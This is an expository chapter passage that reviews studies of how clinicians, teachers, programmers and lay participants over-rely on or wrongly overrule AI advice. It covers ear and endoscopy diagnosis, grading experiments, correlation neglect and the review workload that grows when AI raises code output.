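Two studies published in 2025 did record what people answered without the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden between September 2023 and June 2024. Participants saw 21 pictures of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each. For each picture, they chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. They then saw the same pictures in a new order, with probabilities for the three diagnoses that were presented as an AI's. One of the researchers had made these probabilities up, and they favoured a wrong diagnosis for three of the pictures.

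Hedman and colleagues report a bias index, which amounts to the number of correct first diagnoses that people gave up after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. Overall, participants gave up 174 and kept 148, for an index of 1.2. The index fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice.

On the three misleading pictures, the most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right diagnoses, compared with 58% for the students. That gives these doctors an index of 0.9, and the paper concludes that they were not misled because it treats 1 as the point above which the AI misleads people. Some of the abandoned diagnoses reflect ordinary variation, since participants also abandoned 9% of their right first diagnoses when the AI agreed with them. But most probably don't, because these doctors' accuracy on the misleading pictures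 fell from 56% to 36%. With only three such pictures, the difference between the doctors and the students could be chance.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 study of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant looked at three sets of X-rays of the hand or arm, drawn from a pool of 21, and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced a real AI, followed by the AI's answer and stated confidence. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 sets.

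The table below shows how accuracy changed in both studies. The "share of possible gain" is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest possible rise, and the "share of right answers lost" is the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy. If people adopted the AI's answer at random, the two shares would be equal.

| Group | AI right: accuracy alone, then with AI | Share of possible gain | AI wrong: accuracy alone, then with AI | Share of right answers lost |
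|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% to 83% | 45% | 35% to 17% | 51% |
| Doctors, up to 5 years | 64% to 81% | 47% | 40% to 24% | 40% |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 67% to 83% | 48% | 42% to 27% | 36% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 71% to 87% | 55% | 56% to 36% | 36% |
| Student radiographers | 44% to 57% | 23% | 59% to 49% | 16% |
| Qualified radiographers | 51% to 65% | 30% | 69% to 64% | 6% |

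Medical students accepted wrong advice about as readily as right advice. The most experienced doctors relied on the AI nearly as much overall, but they accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The two groups of radiographers differed in the same direction. If the less experienced groups had simply deferred more to the AI, they would also have achieved a larger share of the possible gain, so they probably could not recognise its mistakes.

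The students had three diagnoses to choose from and got 35% of the misleading pictures right on their own, close to what guessing would achieve. When a student abandoned a right diagnosis on one of these pictures, it had often been a lucky guess. Like Anna, the students who guessed had in effect no independent answer, even though the researchers had made them write one down.

Neither study is strong enough to settle the question. Hedman and colleagues report 83% overall accuracy with right advice, but their count of individual decisions implies 78%. If the lower figure is correct, at least some of the gains in the table are too large. The radiography results on wrong verdicts come from 53 final decisions by students and 39 by qualified staff. Chance could easily produce the difference between a fall of 9.6 points and one of 4.3, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under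 any condition. Many participants also looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone.

Rainey and colleagues have firmer evidence that students changed their minds more often. Students reported a change of mind after the AI's verdict in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The extra changes don't seem to have helped the students much, since they gained no more than the radiographers when the AI was right. The heatmap, which participants had to interpret themselves, may even have hurt the students. Their overall accuracy fell from 50% to 46% after they saw it, while the radiographers' accuracy stayed at 57%.

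### Trainees who missed a diagnosis in the notes

Deference better explains the results of a small study of autism referrals. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to read four children's records each and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion.

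| Clinicians | Without the software | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 65% (13 of 20) | 69% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Training completed | 68% (15 of 22) | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |

Trainees followed the software more, whether it was right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the software's correctness (p = 0.031), but the 0% figure is based on only four decisions. An exact test, which is safer with such small numbers, gives p of about 0.08 when comparing none in four with four in six.

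One record makes the result more striking, though no more certain. The researchers had forgotten to delete a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and both trainees who saw its suggestion got the case wrong. Three of the four trainees who read the record without the software got it right. Nobody knows whether the two trainees who saw the suggestion overlooked the sentence or distrusted it.

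The software also raised trainees' confidence, from 0.70 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Fully trained clinicians were already confident without the software, and their average rose only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.50. These changes are uncertain too, but they suggest that an AI may make novices more confident without making them more accurate. Novices would then lose a useful reason to look something up or ask a colleague.

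### Years of experience among specialists

Among specialists, more experience also seems to go with less reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the participants in their pathology experiment into four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. Relative reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in band (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). That adds up to 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, a fairly large difference when average reliance was about 0.5.

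But only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. It also covers reliance on all of the AI's figures, including the accurate ones. The measure counts ordinary variation between a person's two estimates as reliance, so less experienced pathologists could score higher just by being less consistent.

In the same analysis, each additional point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, went with 0.03 less reliance, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Experience still had an effect after controlling for confidence, which suggests that it does more than make people surer of themselves, although a single confidence rating per image is a rough measure.

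In a study of wound diagnosis that Leroy and colleagues cite, certified training and a physician's level of experience made people significantly less likely to agree with wrong AI recommendations, though they still sometimes did.

### Questions that most people couldn't answer

Outside medicine, it is easier to make everyone a novice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did so in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong. More capable models often got most of them right, so the experiments measure how people react to wrong answers, not how often current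 chatbots give them.

Most people didn't know the details, but some did or guessed well. Without the AI and with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right, compared with 9.2% when the AI was available.

Looking at "don't know" responses separately shows where the additional mistakes came from. These are the results of the third experiment for participants who had no money at stake:

| | Right | "Don't know" | Wrong |
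|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| With AI on request | 11% | 2% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, while admissions of ignorance fell by about 30 points and right answers by 17. So, on balance, roughly two thirds of the additional mistakes came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. A count of negative consultations would miss all of these mistakes.

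People also became much more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers also became less accurate and more confident.

In the last three experiments, the researchers paid a random half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "don't know". In the second and third experiments, participants had to ask for the AI's answer, and those with money at stake asked less often. Among participants with the AI, the incentive raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% in the second experiment, from 11% to 16% in the third, and from 7% to 14% in the fourth, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. Participants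 without the AI still did much better, with 27% to 33% of their answers right.

Payments did less to restore "don't know" responses. In the third experiment, they raised the share of these responses from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, while 41% of the responses without the AI were "don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect of the payments, but they found no sign of that in any of the three experiments.

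Under this payment rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake and access to the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering must have looked worthwhile to them, but they were right 17% of the time. In the third experiment, judging by the averages, participants with the AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and those without it lost about 3 cents. A larger penalty might make such people more careful, but it works poorly when they don't suspect they are wrong.

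Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to. The payments led some people to override the AI successfully, which partly supports this conclusion. But even with money at stake, people with the AI gave only about half as many right answers as people without it. Perhaps 10 cents was too little, or a confident wrong answer makes a faint memory harder to trust or retrieve. The experiments also didn't compare film buffs with other people, so they show what happens when people know little, and are only indirect evidence of what expertise would change.

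These results suggest a limit to the common advice to form your own view before looking at the AI's. A novice's own view is often "I don't know", and these participants gave that up very easily. Treating "I don't know" as a reason to consult other sources might help more, but nobody recorded whether participants did so.

### Programmers and other users

There is less evidence on programmers. In an experiment reported in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers solved a programming exercise alone and then saw AI-written solutions. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the code participants submitted resembled the AI's. Participants adopted more of the AI's code when it came with explanatory comments, regardless of their expertise. Comments make code easier to follow, but they also make it look more finished. The experiment did not count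 the mistakes in the code participants adopted.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), which is about business users judging AI-written data analyses, summarises earlier work as finding that both novices and experts struggle to detect errors in code from language models. If so, programming expertise may help less than medical expertise seems to, perhaps because code can read well and still contain a bug. This is speculation until someone gives novices and experts the same faulty code and compares how often each group accepts it.

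Many people seem to have trouble recognising mistakes even when they are willing to object. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since right advice was three times as common, they rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. Richer presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it but didn't make them better at choosing when to.

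### How accurate the AI has to be

The evidence is mixed on whether right advice helps novices most, as one would expect given that they have more room to improve. Among the doctors in the ear study, those with up to five years of practice improved most overall, from 61% to 73%, but the most experienced made nearly the same gain, from 69% to 80%. Qualified radiographers gained slightly more from right verdicts than students did. In the mammography experiment, all groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Inexperienced readers would probably have been less accurate alone, in which case they gained most, but their accuracy without suggestions was not measured.

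Whether an AI helps a group on balance depends on how often it is right. If right advice raises accuracy by a gain *G* and wrong advice lowers it by a harm *H*, the two cancel when

AI accuracy = *H* / (*G* + *H*)

For the medical students in the ear study, *G* was 14 points and *H* was 18, so the break-even point is 18 / 32, or about 56%. At that accuracy, the AI's right advice on 56 of 100 pictures would add about eight right diagnoses (56 × 0.14), and its wrong advice on the other 44 would remove about eight (44 × 0.18). The fictitious AI was right on 86% of the pictures, so the students gained about ten percentage points overall, even though their accuracy halved when its advice was wrong.

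| Group | Gain from right advice | Harm from wrong advice | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 14 points | 18 points | 56% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 16 points | 20 points | 56% |
| Student radiographers | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 42% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 23% |

The most experienced doctors lost slightly more points to wrong advice than the students did, because they had more correct diagnoses to lose. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, but their break-even point was the same as the students'. A low overreliance rate therefore doesn't imply a low break-even point, and a hospital deciding who should use a tool needs to know both.

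The break-even point also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, and the AI's mistakes are no harder for them than other cases, they break even when the AI is as accurate as they are alone. In the ear study, the AI made its mistakes on pictures that people also found hard, so they had fewer right answers to give up by following it. People who followed an AI just as readily would lose more right answers if it failed on easy cases.

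The formula gives all mistakes the same weight and assumes that people rely on the AI equally whatever its accuracy. But radiographers lost some trust while working with an AI that was right only 57% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. Novices may be slower to adjust their trust in ordinary work, since people who can't recognise an AI's mistakes will also overestimate how often it is right.

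## How experts come to miss AI errors

Experts can recognise mistakes that novices can't, but the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. How this happens depends on what the expert would have concluded alone. Suppose a scan shows a small tumour. If the radiologist and the AI both miss it, she has no reason to look again, which is false confirmation. If she sees the tumour but drops her finding because the AI marks the scan as clear and she thinks it reads scans better than she does, she defers to it. If the AI marks a tumour she missed and she overrules the AI, she rejects correct advice. The tumour goes untreated in all three cases, but in the third the mistake is the radiologist's, not the AI's.

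### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

An expert who disagrees with an AI knows that one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a warning of a possible mistake. How many of the AI's mistakes lead to disagreement depends on whether the two tend to get the same cases wrong. In this invented example, an expert and an AI each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong.

| Out of 100 cases | Unrelated mistakes | Related mistakes |
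|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the expert wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only the AI wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that disagreement reveals | 80% | 40% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but it looks better when its mistakes are related to the expert's, because the two then agree in 84 cases instead of 68. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, but when there are more possible answers, the expert and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and the expert can notice that they disagree.

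In practice, people and AI often make mistakes on the same cases, since a blurred image, for example, is hard for both. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed data from an earlier trial in which 22 endoscopists looked for cancerous or precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged the videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers counted 1,034 pairs of diagnoses.

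| Diagnosis without the AI | AI's verdict | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists had also been wrong without it in 55% of cases, compared with 27% when the AI was right. Disagreement therefore revealed only about 45% of the AI's mistakes. The AI and the final diagnosis were both wrong in 99 cases. The endoscopist had already made a mistake in 79 of these and gave up a correct diagnosis in the other 20. Some of the 79 may not strictly be false confirmations, since an endoscopist and an AI can be wrong about different parts of the same video.

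It would be unfair to blame the AI for all 79 errors, because those diagnoses were wrong without it, but its mistakes removed a chance to correct them. Endoscopists corrected 36% of their wrong diagnoses when the AI contradicted them, and 6% when the AI was wrong too. If the AI had been right in the 84 cases where both were wrong, and the endoscopists had responded as they did elsewhere, they would have corrected about 30 diagnoses instead of 5. The number would probably have been lower, because these videos seem to have been harder.

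Rosenbacke found a larger share of such errors when medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. According to the summary in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. In the Barrett's study, they made up at most 79 of 264 errors (30%), because the endoscopists also made many mistakes that the AI had contradicted. The share depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well people use correct advice, so the two-thirds figure does not apply generally.

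### What the pathologists' estimates show

An AI rarely repeats a pathologist's percentage exactly, so the researchers in the pathology experiment had to define confirmation by how close the AI's figure was to the pathologist's first estimate. They first looked at cases in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was more than five percentage points off. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. Pathologists ended up closer to the AI when its figure had been close to their first estimate.

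That would happen even without confirmation bias. Someone who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's figure keeps 61% of the original gap, whether the gap was 5 points or 50. The team recognised this problem and ran a second analysis of cases where both of the pathologist's estimates were more than five points off. They used it to estimate how much weight the first estimate and the AI's figure each had in the final one.

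| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence in the final estimate (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The AI's figure had more weight when it was close to the pathologist's own, and the team concludes that the AI caused confirmation bias. But these weights are unreliable, because when two figures are at most 15 points apart, it is hard to tell which one someone followed. Raising the AI's weight from 0.43 to 0.60, and lowering the first estimate's weight by the same amount, moves the final estimate by less than three points, well within the ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image. The two groups were also selected differently. To count as close, the AI had to be wrong in the same direction as the pathologist,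 but in the other group it could be right or wrong.

The difference in confidence fits false reassurance. But pathologists may have felt surer about images that looked clear-cut, and the AI's estimates for those images were also more likely to be close to theirs. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing different pathologists the same image and randomly varying whether the AI repeats their mistake.

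The team expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the coefficient, 0.61 overall, was lower with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65). They infer that time pressure weakened the bias, perhaps because hurried people accept the AI's figure whether or not it matches their own, but they report no test of the difference. The coefficient also falls whenever people move further towards the AI for any reason. It would drop from 0.65 to 0.56 if pathologists moved 35% of the way without the countdown and 44% with it. The drop may therefore simply reflect the countdown's effect on measured reliance, and it is weak evidence about confirmation bias.

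### Why people prefer an AI that agrees with them

In a 2024 study by Bashkirova and Krpan, psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgment. Those who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of recommendations they disagreed with. Teachers in a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues were also reluctant to accept an AI's recommendations that contradicted their beliefs about their students.

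Some of this preference is reasonable. In the example with unrelated mistakes, the AI is right in 94% of the cases where it agrees with the expert and in half of those where it doesn't, so an expert who has no other information should trust it more when it agrees. The preference becomes harmful when the expert stops considering the disagreements. An expert who accepts the AI only when it agrees still gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong, but is now more confident in at least the wrong answers that the AI repeated.

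People may also prefer an AI that is less helpful to them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like mistakes than with an equally accurate one whose mistakes were unlike a human's. The second AI is more useful for catching a person's own mistakes because it is less likely to fail on the same cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

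When two sources rest on the same evidence, their agreement may add little further evidence. Correlation neglect is the habit of treating such sources as independent. In the example with related mistakes, an expert who does this expects 6% of the agreed answers to be wrong, but 14% are.

That misjudgment affects the expert's decision to check. If a check has an 80% chance of finding a mistake, missing one would cost £50, and the expert's time is worth £1 a minute, an agreed answer is worth checking for up to 5.7 minutes. The expert thinks the limit is 2.4 minutes, and so would see a worthwhile four-minute check as a waste of time.

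*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much the value of a second opinion can depend on its independence. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do so independently, it rises to 83%. But if the AI just repeats the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the repeated flag for independent evidence could start treating people who are very likely healthy.

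Their model works out when an AI's advice harms someone who neglects correlation. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues and average them. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, the advice always helps. Above that, it helps only if

AI's precision > (2 · overlap − 1) · (precision of prior knowledge + precision of the person's clues)

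where precision measures how closely a source tends to hit the truth (formally, it is one divided by the variance). Set the precision of both prior knowledge and the person's clues to 1, as the paper does in its illustrations, and take an AI with half that precision. The person's average squared error is then 0.50 alone. With the AI's advice it falls to 0.44 if the overlap is a quarter, but rises to 0.52 if the overlap is three quarters. At an overlap of three quarters, the AI would have to be more precise than the person before its advice helped, and by then the AI alone would do better than the two together.

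In the model, the advice does harm only because people count some of the evidence twice. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the advice, because they could discount what they already knew. Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI systems improve, if newer systems draw on the same pool of information. Developers could reduce the overlap by training an AI to predict what people miss.

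The paper contains no experiment but cites earlier evidence that people neglect correlation, including a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring, who has also studied fact-checkers, says people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If so, more experience with scans may not help much, because an expert who reads scans very well can still misjudge how much weight to give the AI's agreement.

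### Giving way to a system that seems competent

Experts also give up answers they had right, or could easily have got right. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of an AI label by asking 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10. The student's work had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. Half of the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which should have received an 8, so the mark was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct part, which should have received a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

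| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Original mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given them. The paper reports a difference of 22%, which is the adjusted estimate relative to the average for the colleague's marks, but the averages themselves differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include the effect found for harsh marks, but a separate analysis of all the teachers together found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

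The wrong mark itself mattered more than its label. The original mark was three points off, and teachers' marks were still 1.4 points off on average when it was labelled as a colleague's. Under either label, teachers left larger errors when the original mark was too lenient, so leniency seems to have bothered them less.

The teachers needed almost no expertise to find the right mark, because counting the correct parts was enough. Difficulty in recognising the mistake is therefore a poor explanation, so this is better evidence of deference than most medical studies provide. But no student's grade depended on the answer, and each completed survey earned a charity €0.50 whatever mark the teacher gave, so a teacher had little to lose by leaving the mark roughly where it was.

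Goulas and colleagues attribute the result to the AI's perceived competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and ratings of its responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate causes. Teachers also gave the ratings after they had given their marks, and a teacher who had just left a mark standing may have rated its source more kindly to be consistent. The paper also contradicts itself. Its explanation requires that the AI label raised perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able for both harsh and lenient marks. Teachers evidently deferred somewhat more to a harsh AI, but their reason remains uncertain.

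They weren't keen to let an AI grade, either, with an average willingness of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. People can apparently dislike handing a decision to an AI and still leave its mistakes uncorrected.

Physicians defer to language models too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. The article doesn't say how large the effect was. The trial is closer than the grading experiment to the work in which deference does harm, because physicians can't settle a diagnosis by counting items on a checklist.

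### How a wrong label can produce its own evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who use an AI for long enough find out where it fails. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of practice treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided for each patient whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

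Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and recommended for treatment, and to 56% of the others. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the correct answer was 50. Their average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive, which was too optimistic, and 51 for the others, which was about right.

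The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. With those treatment rates, one would expect about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive to recover, but only 14 of the other 30. A physician who remembers how many patients recovered in each group will conclude that the labels were right. The correct comparison is between treated patients, who recovered equally often under both labels. To see what the drug adds, physicians also need untreated patients for comparison, but they left only about three of the highly sensitive group untreated.

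"Struggle to learn" is a slightly harsh description of the result, though. A typical physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates can easily differ by more than 20 points by chance, so 60 patients couldn't rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity. A physician who trusted the label at the start could reasonably keep some of that trust. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't realise that either, which is harder to excuse.

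An earlier study with ordinary internet users, published in 2025, found the same pattern. The physicians' medical knowledge couldn't help them because both the disease and the drug were invented. The habit of comparing treated with untreated patients, which is part of medical training, could have helped, but on average it didn't protect them. In a real hospital, the effect could last much longer because doctors rarely learn what would have happened to the patients they didn't treat.

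### Overruling an AI that was right

In the Barrett's oesophagus study, endoscopists often made the opposite mistake and rejected correct advice. Of the 264 wrong diagnoses they made with the AI's help, 165 went against correct advice. In 154 of the 165, they kept a mistake they had made without the AI, and in the other 11 they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI supported. When asked why, they often couldn't give a reason beyond the advice not feeling right.

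Roser and colleagues suggest that about 16% more cases would have come out right if the endoscopists had trusted the AI blindly. That figure includes the 165 mistakes they would have avoided but leaves out the 55 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain is 110 cases, which would have raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, from 74.5% to 85.1%. This is still a large gain, but the overreliance rate would also have risen, because blind trust would let through all of the AI's mistakes instead of 64%. An institution that tries only to reduce the number of AI mistakes let through could easily end up with more mistakes overall.

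The paper suggests that experts were especially reluctant to take advice. When the AI was right and endoscopists changed their diagnosis, 5 of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. The reported p-value is 0.042, but an exact test gives about 0.06, and even that test treats decisions by the same person as independent. The groups differ much less when compared across all cases.

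| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with the AI | 75% | 74% |
| Wrong although the AI was right | 19% | 19% |
| Gave up a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |

Experts and non-experts ignored correct advice about equally often, and they were about equally likely to give up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. The experts were more confident throughout, whether or not they performed better. The figures deserve some caution because the paper reports four experts, but its counts would fit six experts and 16 non-experts who each judged 47 videos.

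The AI's highlighting sometimes stayed on a spot for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered in and out. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Flickering may therefore be a useful sign that the AI's prediction is uncertain, although nobody told the endoscopists to read it that way, and the highlighting probably flickered more on difficult videos.

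### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

An oncologist may know a lot about tumours but little about how image software fails, while the opposite may be true of a software engineer. Knowledge of the subject makes experts more likely to have the right answer from the start and to recognise a wrong one when they check (a higher *d*). Knowledge of the AI should help them judge which outputs to suspect, and so when to check.

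There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject partly protects people, as it did in the mammography experiment. But the experts in the Barrett's study did no better than their colleagues, and among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with teaching experience.

Subject knowledge protects against false confirmation mainly because experts make fewer mistakes for an AI to confirm. The mistakes they still make are likely to be on difficult cases, where the AI is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI gets 20 cases wrong. An expert would get 6 of them wrong on her own, and she gives up her right answer for the AI's wrong one on 2 of the other 14. Eight mistakes get through, 6 of them by false confirmation. Training her to keep her answer when she is right and the AI disagrees could prevent at most 2 of the 8.

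Being comfortable with technology doesn't seem to help experts catch AI errors and may even make them worse at it. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49 points), were under 51 (0.46) or had a master's or doctoral degree (0.44), but no clear effect among the others. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The median literacy score was also 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the lower group must still have thought themselves fairly capable.

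Self-rated technological literacy isn't the same as knowledge of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every week to prepare lessons may never have tested it on work they had already marked. We also can't infer much about what people know from their opinion of AI. In the first drug experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes towards AI nor how reliable they found this one had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug, although attitudes did have an effect in the emissions experiment.

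More specific knowledge looks more promising, as Cabrera and colleagues found with descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. Roser and colleagues propose training endoscopists on typical failures, using annotated cases and practice with real-time feedback, but they haven't tested it. To help with false confirmation, such training would also have to cover the mistakes that doctors and the AI tend to share. A doctor who knows only that the AI errs on one video in seven will still relax when it agrees with her, but knowing that they both tend to misread an irregular surface gives her a reason to look again at the videos on which they agree.

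## Checking under workload: code review, court filings and AI-assisted review

Even an expert who knows which mistakes she shares with an AI needs time to recheck the work, and AI can leave her less time for each piece by giving her more to review. Suppose a team's reviewers have ten hours a week for 40 pieces of work, or 15 minutes each. If AI then helps the authors produce 80 pieces and the reviewers' hours stay the same, the reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each.

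The number of mistakes that get through can then much more than double. Say one piece in ten contains a mistake, which takes five minutes to find on average. On the search curve described earlier, reviewers miss 5% of mistakes if they look for 15 minutes and 22% if they look for half as long. Before AI, the 40 pieces contained four mistakes a week, and about 0.2 got through. Now the 80 pieces contain eight, and about 1.8 get through, nine times as many. If a mistake takes 15 minutes to find on average, the weekly number rises only from 1.5 to 4.9, because the reviewers were already missing many.

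Unlike people in a laboratory who have a time limit on each item, these reviewers can divide their time as they like. They could spend 15 minutes each on half of the pieces and approve the rest without checking them. If they choose the half at random, about 4.2 mistakes a week get through, but if they know which half contains the mistakes, only 0.4 do. Expertise therefore becomes more valuable as volume grows, yet a company can't quickly get more of it. If only two of ten reviewers understand the payment system, every change to that system waits for those two or goes to somebody less likely to notice a mistake.

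A backlog also makes each minute more valuable, so under the checking rule fewer checks are worth the time they take. Rejecting a piece of work becomes less attractive too, because the work comes back for a second review.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

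Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09, though AI may not account for all of it. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a factor of 1.46. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

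| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

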